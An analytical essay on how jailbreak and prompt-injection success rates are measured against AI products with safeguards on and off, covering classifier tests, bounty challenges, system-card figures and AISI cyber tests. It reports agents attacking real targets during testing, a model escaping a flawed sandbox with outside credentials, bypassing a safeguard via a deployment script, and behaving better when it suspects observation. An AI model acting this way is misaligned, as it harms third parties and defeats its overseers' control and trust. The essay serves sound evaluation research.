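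*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which is about copying a model by collecting its answers, lists cost, rate limits and monitoring by the provider as practical constraints on an attacker's queries. Attackers can get around some of these controls. OpenAI alleges, for example, that DeepSeek sent queries through third parties to avoid detection. Testers can build such constraints into an experiment. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the attacks it compares equal query budgets to represent both the cost of queries and the risk of detection.

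A fixed limit on queries gives less protection when the replies help the attacker. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) estimates how many queries an attack needs from how much each reply reveals about whether it is working. By its estimate, an attack that takes about 1,000 queries when the replies reveal almost nothing could take as few as 10 if each reply revealed one bit of information, equivalent to the answer to a yes-or-no question. A daily limit of 100 messages would seriously slow the first attack but not the second.

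## Tests by developers and government institutes with safeguards on and off

AI companies, and a few government testers to whom they give special access, can run the same attacks on the same model and change only the safeguards. Outsiders who attack a commercial product can rarely switch off one of its filters to see what the model would have done without it.

### Constitutional Classifiers, with and without

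Anthropic published an early test of this kind in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one filter that checks the input and another that checks the answer as the model writes it. The researchers trained both filters on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

In the main automated test in Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), jailbreaks that asked about chemical weapons succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. On 5,000 ordinary claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

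The 86% partly reflects how the team chose the prompts. They kept only those that worked on a helpful-only model, which has no safety training.

A second comparison used prompts that people had written while attacking an earlier prototype. On a random sample of these, the success rate was about 16% for a helpful-only model, 14% for the ordinary safety-trained model, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Sharma and colleagues think the first two rates are low because the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. The judge also required more detail than in the automated test.

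The classifiers stopped about 95% of the otherwise successful attacks in both tests, although the attack success rates without them were 86% in one test and 14% in the other. Comparing the 14% without classifiers in one test with the 4.4% with classifiers in the other would make the classifiers look much less effective than they were.

The 0.5% figure comes from a prototype that refused about 44% of claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later version covering the same range of weapons had a false positive rate of about 1.74% and did even better on the sampled prompts, but no one had written those prompts to target it. The much smaller increase in refusals, 0.38 points, is for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons.

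### The bounty programme and the public challenge

The prototype's attackers came from a bounty programme that paid up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 or more hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained one, even when an answer needed only half the detail that a helpful-only model would give.

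Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still be worrying. Several did, and nine reports had answers that met the half-detail standard on more than six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues reply that many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because a long answer can collect points through length alone. Both points seem right, and the lack of a universal jailbreak does not show that no harmful information leaked.

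One report appeared to contain answers to everything. This was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the fault.

Anthropic then opened a version for chemical-weapons questions to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it. The test had eight questions, and no one passed all of them in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

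A few hundred people needed six days to find a universal jailbreak. That is more informative than the negligible attack success rate of one universal jailbreak in 300,000 chats, because the discoverer, or anyone who learns of the jailbreak, can reuse it. The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could have updated them and investigated accounts that kept triggering them.

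### What replaced them

Anthropic has since redesigned the system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the input filter with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. To reduce computation, they then used a lightweight classifier to screen everything and a better one to check only what the first had flagged. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, which sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

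Paid red teamers attacked each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
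| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the final version the most robust they evaluated. The counts suggest this but are too small to establish it. If the final version and the previous generation were equally vulnerable, a split at least as uneven as 1 to 13 would occur about 15% of the time. The guarded model also changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the team expects the classifiers to matter more than the model.

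The final version's refusal rate is 0.05%, compared with 0.38% in 2025, but a version of the older design retrained for the same study refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the redesign. The reduction in computing overhead is much clearer, with the final version using about 3.5% of the previous generation's overhead.

Test results can depend heavily on who the attackers are. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

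By 2026, Anthropic's filters covered more topics and blocked more. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, on average, less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a safeguard. This is a share of sessions rather than queries and includes cybersecurity, so it can't be compared with the 0.05%. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is the detection rate for one known attack.

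Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If they are, most of the removed blocks were probably false alarms, but blocks would also fall if the classifiers had started missing attacks.

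### Paired rates for prompt injection

Anthropic also publishes prompt-injection success rates, with and without safeguards, in the system cards that accompany its new models. The table adds earlier figures for Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets the model operate a web browser.

| Model | Setting | Attempts behind each rate | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|

| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, thinking on | Single attempts in 129 environments | 31.5% | 0.5% |
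| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, thinking on | Up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5 | Claude for Chrome | About 2,200 to 3,200 single attempts | 8.0% | 1.4% |

The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. For the newer Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero for browser agents across 129 scenarios. A single rate doesn't show how much the safeguards contributed. In the coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed without safeguards, so adding them could not have lowered the measured success rate.

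Opus 4.6's rates are the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, while Opus 4.8's are averages over single attempts, so the safeguards seem to do far less for Opus 4.6 than a like-for-like comparison might show. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time, slightly more than the 57.1% for Opus 4.6. The actual 200-attempt figure for Opus 4.8 could be much lower, because a single environment where two thirds of attacks succeeded would be enough to produce an average of 0.5% over 129 environments.

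The scenarios used to test Opus 4.6 varied in how vulnerable they were. Single attempts without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts would have succeeded in almost all of them, but they failed in about a fifth. VentureBeat does not give a single-attempt rate with safeguards, so their effect on a casual attacker is unclear.

"With safeguards" can also mean very different levels of protection. For Claude for Chrome, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker, a program that tried and combined many injection techniques known to be effective. Its success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% with the model alone, 7.6% with the safeguards customers previously had, and 1.4% with improved ones. The difference between 8.0% and 7.6% is small enough to be chance.

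OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has no comparable pair of prompt injection results with safeguards on and off. According to VentureBeat, its prompt injection test covers only connectors to outside services and only attacks that OpenAI already knew about. The result is a robustness score, where higher is better, so a reader could mistake a good score for a high attack success rate.

### What customers can switch off

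An attack success rate measured without safeguards matters directly to customers if they can end up using the model without them. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) explains that Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. Auto Mode became the default in mid-August 2026, but it is optional, and test results with it on don't apply to anyone who has turned it off.

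Developers who build on the API also start without the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that Anthropic advises these developers to add comparable safeguards.

Ordinary customers can't remove the cybersecurity and biology classifiers. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable with strict classifiers and Mythos with more permissive ones. Organisations must apply for direct access to Mythos and pass a check, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A test with these classifiers relaxed can indicate what a vetted customer might do, or what could happen if the vetting failed, but it doesn't describe the product available to everyone else.

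A new model can also refuse fewer malicious requests than its predecessor even as the product's safeguards become stricter. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, but Anthropic released it with classifiers temporarily set to block more borderline cyber requests. The test without safeguards therefore can't show whether an attacker would get more from the released product than from its predecessor.

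### Why the UK institute switches classifiers off

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests models before and after release. It asks developers to let it disable their cyber classifiers so that it can measure what the models can do. If a filter stopped a run halfway, AISI would not know whether the model could have finished. AISI also gives some agents access to the open internet, which a capable human attacker would have. It states that disabled classifiers combined with internet access do not reflect how models are made available to the public.

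In July 2026 these conditions led to real incidents. In 10 of the 122 tests AISI ran on seven models, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, given that the classifiers were off and internet access was deliberately provided. AISI asks for "caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol is commercially available in the configuration AISI tested.

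In 10 of 122 runs (8%) of an AISI cybersecurity challenge, the agents went after targets outside the challenge on their own initiative. Nobody was attacking the models, so the 8% is not an attack success rate and can't be used to estimate how often a customer could get a public version to carry out such an attack. Estimating that would take a test in which people tried to misuse the product while its classifiers were running. The classifiers would probably have stopped some of the unprompted actions too, but there is no way to tell how many without matching runs with them on.

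The result is more useful to people who run these models without cyber classifiers, such as the developers' own staff and testing partners. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, but a fair comparison with Sol would also need the number of runs each model had.

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, which attempted supply-chain attacks against simulated open-source maintainers, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Such attacks tamper with software that other people's programs depend on. A simulation by OpenAI was more favourable to Astra, with 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. The flagged cases included using a service credential to read Slack messages and changing a deployment script to get around a safeguard. Astra had fewer flags overall, but more than Sol for searching for credentials. Socket concludes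 that Astra behaved better in the settings OpenAI tested, which doesn't establish that it will stay within its task everywhere.

Anthropic also tests conduct, but with a weakened control instead of a missing one. It ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately flawed sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by getting out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, apart from its twin, Fable 5.2. Some of the improvement could therefore come from behaving better when observed, and Anthropic accepts that this makes real-world conduct harder to predict.

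### Who ran the tests and who can check them

Anthropic built the Constitutional Classifiers, wrote the automated attacks and designed the grading, which gave it many opportunities to favour its own system, even unintentionally. The human tests were more independent, since the attackers came from outside, knew the system's general architecture and earned more if they succeeded. Anthropic still decided what counted as a universal jailbreak. It published both the successful jailbreak from the public challenge and the experts' success against the two-stage system, which is some evidence of candour.

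In the public challenge, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic's review found that only 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome with a better grader, so the grader's flaws probably had little effect on the results.

UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI attacked various versions of the newer classifiers. On a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. That supports Anthropic's claim that the model itself improved. For Mythos 5.2, AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, but testing the model doesn't confirm that Fable's classifiers are as robust as before.

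AISI doesn't sell a model, which makes it more independent than a developer, but it relies on developers to switch the filters off. Other researchers can read its methods but can't repeat its tests on the same configurations. AISI also published a 35-page technical report on the July incidents. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the report lists five possible factors behind the agents' behaviour.

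Outsiders are best placed to check the rates with safeguards on, because they can attack the product themselves. A firm that Anthropic commissioned to test Claude Code's Auto Mode ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each and recorded a success rate of 0.00%. Heaton reports that Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, then tried his own attack and succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. The two results are compatible because the firm's 720 runs covered only the scenarios it had thought of.

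## The arguments for bare and for defended targets

Researchers who can't switch off a product's safeguards must choose between attacking the finished product and attacking a model or harness of their own.

The right choice depends partly on the purpose of the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide written when most such research concerned image classifiers, lists three common reasons for testing a defence, which are to prepare for real attackers, to learn how an algorithm behaves in the worst case, and to measure progress in machine learning. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish finding real security holes from advancing scientific understanding, and they want every paper to state which it is for. Testers usually need a defended target to find out how secure a product is, but they can often learn more about why models fail from a bare one.

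### The case for defended targets

Researchers who claim that an attack endangers a product's customers have to test the product with its own settings or explain why a result from other settings should apply to it. Chouldechova and colleagues write a system's answer as L(P; φ), where P is the prompt and φ represents the settings that govern the system, such as the system prompt and the limit on answer length. Filters and account limits can be treated as part of φ too. A success rate measured with one φ is evidence about another only if there is reason to expect the result to carry over.

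Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that most questions about safety cannot be answered without specifying where and how the model will be used. A phishing email, for example, may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, belong mainly outside the model.

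This is a good argument against judging the danger of phishing from a model's refusals, but it covers only part of what attack success rates measure. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse that needs no jailbreak, and they say the argument applies less strongly to prompt injection. They also make exceptions for content that is a problem in any context, including memorised copyrighted text. The argument also counts against relying on product tests alone, because a test of a chatbot, even with all its filters on, can't measure how many of its emails would get past the recipient's spam filter.

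In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe accepts that many safety measures belong in the system or its surroundings. But he maintains that others belong in the model, and that blanket rules excluding either are unhelpful. That seems right, and it implies that researchers should test wherever a developer has put a defence.

Defences also change which attacks matter most. In the document-extraction benchmark, the query block stopped DGEA, the strongest attack on the undefended medical store, but not IKEA, one of the weakest. A developer who planned to install that block but used the undefended ranking to decide what to fix next would have worked on DGEA, which the block already stops.

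Finally, a live product can make an attack much more expensive without changing its success rate. Suppose each message costs the attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. The company flags a share *f* of the messages and closes an account after *m* flags, and a new account costs *a*. Over a long campaign, the average cost of one success is

(*c* + *a* × *f* ÷ *m*) ÷ *p*

Suppose a message costs an attacker one cent and succeeds 1% of the time. If the company never closes accounts, each success costs $1. If the company flags 90% of messages and closes an account after five flags, and a new account costs $20, each success costs $361, even though the success rate per message is still 1%.

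Those figures are invented, but account closures do cost money. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe an artist whom the image generator Midjourney repeatedly suspended while he was studying how it copied existing work. They report that losses from such suspensions, which came without refunds, soon reach hundreds of dollars, and that bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new accounts.

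Narayanan and Kapoor also favour monitoring because hundreds of queries from one account reveal more than any single query, but they noted in 2024 that developers had published too little to show how well it worked. Monitoring is probably least effective against attackers who first develop their prompts on a private model, as the attackers in PLeak did.

### The case for bare models and simple harnesses

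The case for defended targets depends on deployed systems having effective defences. Hundreds of the 1,200 applications in the field test apparently lacked even an instruction to keep the system prompt secret. A model with only a system prompt may be a fairly accurate copy of such an application.

When an attacker runs an open-weight model without filters, the bare model is the real target, and jailbreak success rates may even understate how often the attacker could succeed. Rando and colleagues point out that such an attacker can retrain the model or remove parts of it, and doesn't need to preserve its general abilities as long as it still produces the harmful information. This doesn't apply when someone else runs the model. For example, if a shop builds its customer-service assistant on an open-weight model, a prompt injection still has to get past any filters the shop has installed.

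Results from commercial products are hard to reproduce. Rando and colleagues note that companies update many influential models without announcing it, and that the target is often a whole system with several undisclosed defences. If one team records a 40% success rate in March and another records 10% in June, neither can find out whether the company improved its filter, the company replaced the model, or one of the teams made a mistake. With a downloaded model and published settings, they could at least rerun the test.

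Secrecy also makes it hard to test a defence against an attack adapted to it. Rando and colleagues accept that layered and partly secret defences have clearly helped to protect users, but they object that nobody outside the company can test such a system rigorously. The defences may therefore make the system look safe while making it harder to know whether it is secure. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which itself uses layered defences. The objection is strong, given how well TriShieldRAG did until someone adapted the attack to it.

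They also recommend studying small, well-defined problems that researchers can measure exactly. With image classifiers, for example, researchers limited how far an attacker could change each picture. Even that simplified problem remains unsolved after a decade, and Rando and colleagues see little hope of solving vaguer ones if researchers can't solve it. They acknowledge the opposing view that the field has moved on from artificial problems to real ones, which would make slower progress acceptable because the real problems matter more.

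The arguments for simple harnesses don't apply to every kind of attack. A prompt injection succeeds when an agent does something it shouldn't, such as sending an email, so Rando and colleagues want realistic test environments in which the agent can use tools. They criticise studies that only simulate these environments and use a language model to judge whether the attack succeeded.

### Finding the layer that failed

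If an attack gets through a product's defences, the developer needs to know which one to repair. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) argue in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* that most jailbreak research doesn't identify it. They divide a system's defences into four checkpoints, which examine the wording of the request, its purpose, the wording of the answer, and what the answer would enable someone to do.

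They took 81 harmful requests from existing benchmarks and rephrased them in 13 ways, each meant to get past one of the checkpoints. They sent the resulting prompts, 3,312 in all, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro through the companies' APIs. A language-model judge graded each answer from 0, a full refusal, to 3, full compliance. The ordinary attack success rate counts only the 3s. A weighted rate also gives a third of a point for a 1 and two thirds for a 2.

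Overall, the ordinary rate was 22.6% and the weighted rate was 52.7%. The table shows both, with the ordinary rate first:

| Checkpoint the rephrasing aimed at | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (plain request) | 2% / 7% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 21% |
| Wording of the request | 3% / 10% | 3% / 8% | 12% / 22% |
| Purpose of the request | 7% / 62% | 3% / 45% | 33% / 72% |
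| Wording of the answer | 61% / 87% | 24% / 51% | 34% / 78% |
| What the answer enables | 47% / 82% | 39% / 80% | 33% / 78% |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that output-side defences are the weakest. Their experiment can't establish this, because they never switched a layer off or observed any layer's individual result. They inferred which layer had failed from the one each attack targeted. But a successful attack has passed every layer in its way, and any layer could have stopped an attack that failed. They also describe the four checkpoints as a useful abstraction, not a claim about how the products work, so the APIs may not have had separate output filters.

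The prompts aimed at the output side also contained framing meant to hide a request's purpose. On Gemini, the ordinary success rate was 33% with that framing alone and 33% or 34% with the output-side changes added, so there is no sign that those changes got past any further defense. On GPT-5, however, the rate rose from 7% to 61%, so something about the prompts clearly mattered, although the cause could be the model's training.

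Another problem with the weighted rates is that the judge saw the category of harm but not the original request, so it couldn't check whether an answer supplied what the request had asked for. Some of the rephrased prompts asked how to detect a crime, and the judge might have counted ordinary security advice as a serious leak. It agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 answers, which suggests that it followed the grading scheme but doesn't show that the scheme measures harm.

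Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also repeated 309 combinations of prompt, rephrasing and model ten times. In 91.9% of them, the grades stayed within one level of each other, which they take as evidence that a single run is enough. But only 48.9% got the same grade every time, and a change from 2 to 3 turns a failure into a success under the ordinary rate.

The study shows that the framing of a request can greatly change how these models respond. To find the layer responsible, a researcher must observe the layers separately. Zhang and colleagues did this by having their filter replace each blocked answer with a fixed sentence. Longpre and colleagues list the difficulty of separating the layers in commercial products among the main obstacles to their work.

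### Legal and contractual limits

Researchers who would prefer to test a live product may not have permission. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited activities such as jailbreaking and bypassing safeguards. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same work, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, states that none of the seven developers they assessed offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers.

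Longpre and colleagues attribute some of the popularity of Meta's Llama models as research targets to the fact that researchers can attack a downloaded copy without losing an account. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among colleagues, and they note that it leaves out people whom companies' rules had deterred altogether. Still, it suggests that many studies test bare open models for reasons unrelated to whether those models best suit the research question.

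In the United States, researchers also face some legal risk:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over access to a computer without authorisation, and many violations are crimes. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

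- Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains.

- Anti-fraud law may apply when research involves deception, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025).

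In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI systems from section 1201. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201. An official at the office told IPWatchdog that the research was outside the section's scope. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy reads this as useful confirmation that the research techniques don't violate section 1201. If that reading is correct, the office refused the exemption because researchers didn't need it. The decision did not change companies' terms of service or prevent account bans.

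Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it suspended one. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies, so that companies couldn't favour friendly researchers. Longpre and colleagues also suggest that governments provide separate guidance or protection, because a company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal charges. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

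HackerOne (2026) has since introduced a standard version for its customers. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. This version covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a business that has built a chatbot on another company's model probably could not authorise an attack on the model itself.

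These protections don't always suit the measurement of a success rate. CyberScoop reports that, under its disclosure policy, Anthropic expects security researchers to take only the minimum action needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. One successful attack may be enough for that, but measuring a rate takes hundreds of attempts, most of which may fail. A technical safe harbour also changes the target, because exempting a researcher's account from suspension removes one of the product's defences from the test. The researcher should then report the result as applying to the product without account suspensions.

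### Is an undefended result an upper limit?

A common argument for testing bare models is that the result is an upper limit, because a defence can only make an attack harder. This is true under narrow conditions. Suppose that an attacker sends the same prompts the same number of times to both targets, and that the defence can only block. The model then receives exactly what it would have received without the defence, and its answer either reaches the attacker unchanged or doesn't reach the attacker at all. Every success on the defended system would also have been a success on the bare model, so

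defended success rate = bare success rate × share of successful attacks that get past the defence

The last term can't be more than 1. A test may still record a higher rate with the defence on than with it off, because of chance or errors by the judge.

The block also has to end the attempt. If the conversation continues, the model may read the filter's refusal, and its later answers may differ from those it would have given without the filter.

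Some output filters do more than block. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju describe designs that have the model write another answer when the filter flags one. Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer with probability *p*, and the filter flags a share *h* of harmful answers and a share *g* of harmless ones. If the model keeps trying until an answer passes, the chance that the final answer is harmful is

*p*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

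This exceeds *p* whenever *g* exceeds *h*, that is, when the filter flags harmless answers more often than harmful ones. With *p* at 10%, *h* at 10% and *g* at 30%, the defended rate is 12.5%. A decent filter wouldn't normally do this, but it might if an attack disguised the harmful answers and the model's plain refusals repeated the forbidden words.

The upper limit can also fail when a defence or another part of the system changes what the model sees:

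- Reordering can help an attacker, as the reranker did in the shopping tests.

- Removing material can help too, if a defence mistakenly discards genuine documents and keeps planted ones. TriShieldRAG may have done some harm in this way, although the evidence was weak.

- Rewriting a prompt may remove the wording that would have made the model refuse, as SmoothLLM possibly did with Phi-4.

Even added instructions can backfire, as the advice to be cautious about unreliable evidence did in Dahal and Xiong's tests.

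An undefended result also sets no upper limit on the success rate of attacks that nobody tried, such as the one that recovered far more of ChatGPT's training data than the standard test had. A bare-model test doesn't cover attacks that need the rest of the product either. A model with no access to documents or web pages can't read an instruction hidden in one, so its success rate for that attack is always zero. The upper limit therefore applies only to a specific attack, with a stated number of attempts, against a defence that can only block attacks.

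### A scheme for reporting results

Many of these disagreements would matter less if researchers ran the same attacks on the bare model, again after adding each layer of defense, and finally on the full system. The table shows what such a report could look like. **The product and all the figures are invented.**

*Target: ExampleChat 3.2, tested 1–5 June 2026. Goals: 200 harmful requests. Judge: a language model unrelated to the filters, with two people checking every answer it flagged. False positive rate: measured on 2,000 ordinary requests.*

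| Target | Static attack, 1 attempt | Static attack, 50 attempts | Adaptive attack, 50 attempts | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bare model | 40% | 70% | 85% | 1% |
| + system prompt | 33% | 62% | 82% | 2% |
| + input filter | 8% | 14% | 58% | 4% |
| + output filter | 3% | 6% | 36% | 5% |
| + account limits (full system) | 3% | 4% | 19% | 5% |

Each success rate is the share of the 200 goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. The bare model's false positive rate is how often the model itself refuses harmless requests. In the last row, the attacker has one account per goal and may lose it before using all 50 attempts.

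The input filter cuts the attack success rate from 33% to 8% against one static attempt, but only from 82% to 58% against the adaptive attack. The middle column separates the effect of adapting the attack from that of repeating it. On the bare model, most of the rise from 40% to 85% comes from having 50 attempts, whereas behind the input filter, most of the rise from 8% to 58% comes from adapting the attack.

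Testing each prompt only once can also hide a difference between defences. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) argues against defences that rely on chance. For example, two filters might each stop 90% of attacks that would otherwise always work, but one always makes the same decision about the same prompt, while the other decides afresh each time. Both allow a 10% success rate on one attempt. If the attacker repeats each prompt 22 times, the rate stays at 10% with the consistent filter and rises to about 90% with the random one.

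The judge needs to be independent of the filters because, as Rando and colleagues point out, an output filter that works like the judge removes exactly the answers the judge would have counted. The defence then gets a nearly perfect score even if the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

The measured effect of each layer depends on the order of the layers. In the invented table, the output filter lowers the static single-attempt rate by only five percentage points, but the input filter had already stopped most of the attacks. The output filter might have stopped nearly as many if it had been placed first. A developer considering removing a layer should therefore also test the system with only that layer removed.

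An outsider testing a commercial product can usually fill in only the last row. Recording the version and date helps, but the company may change the product without renaming it. To check for this, the tester can send a small, fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the test. A clear difference between the two results would suggest that the product had changed, and the tester could then report the periods separately. The developer can fill in the other rows, and could let an outside tester repeat some of those tests.
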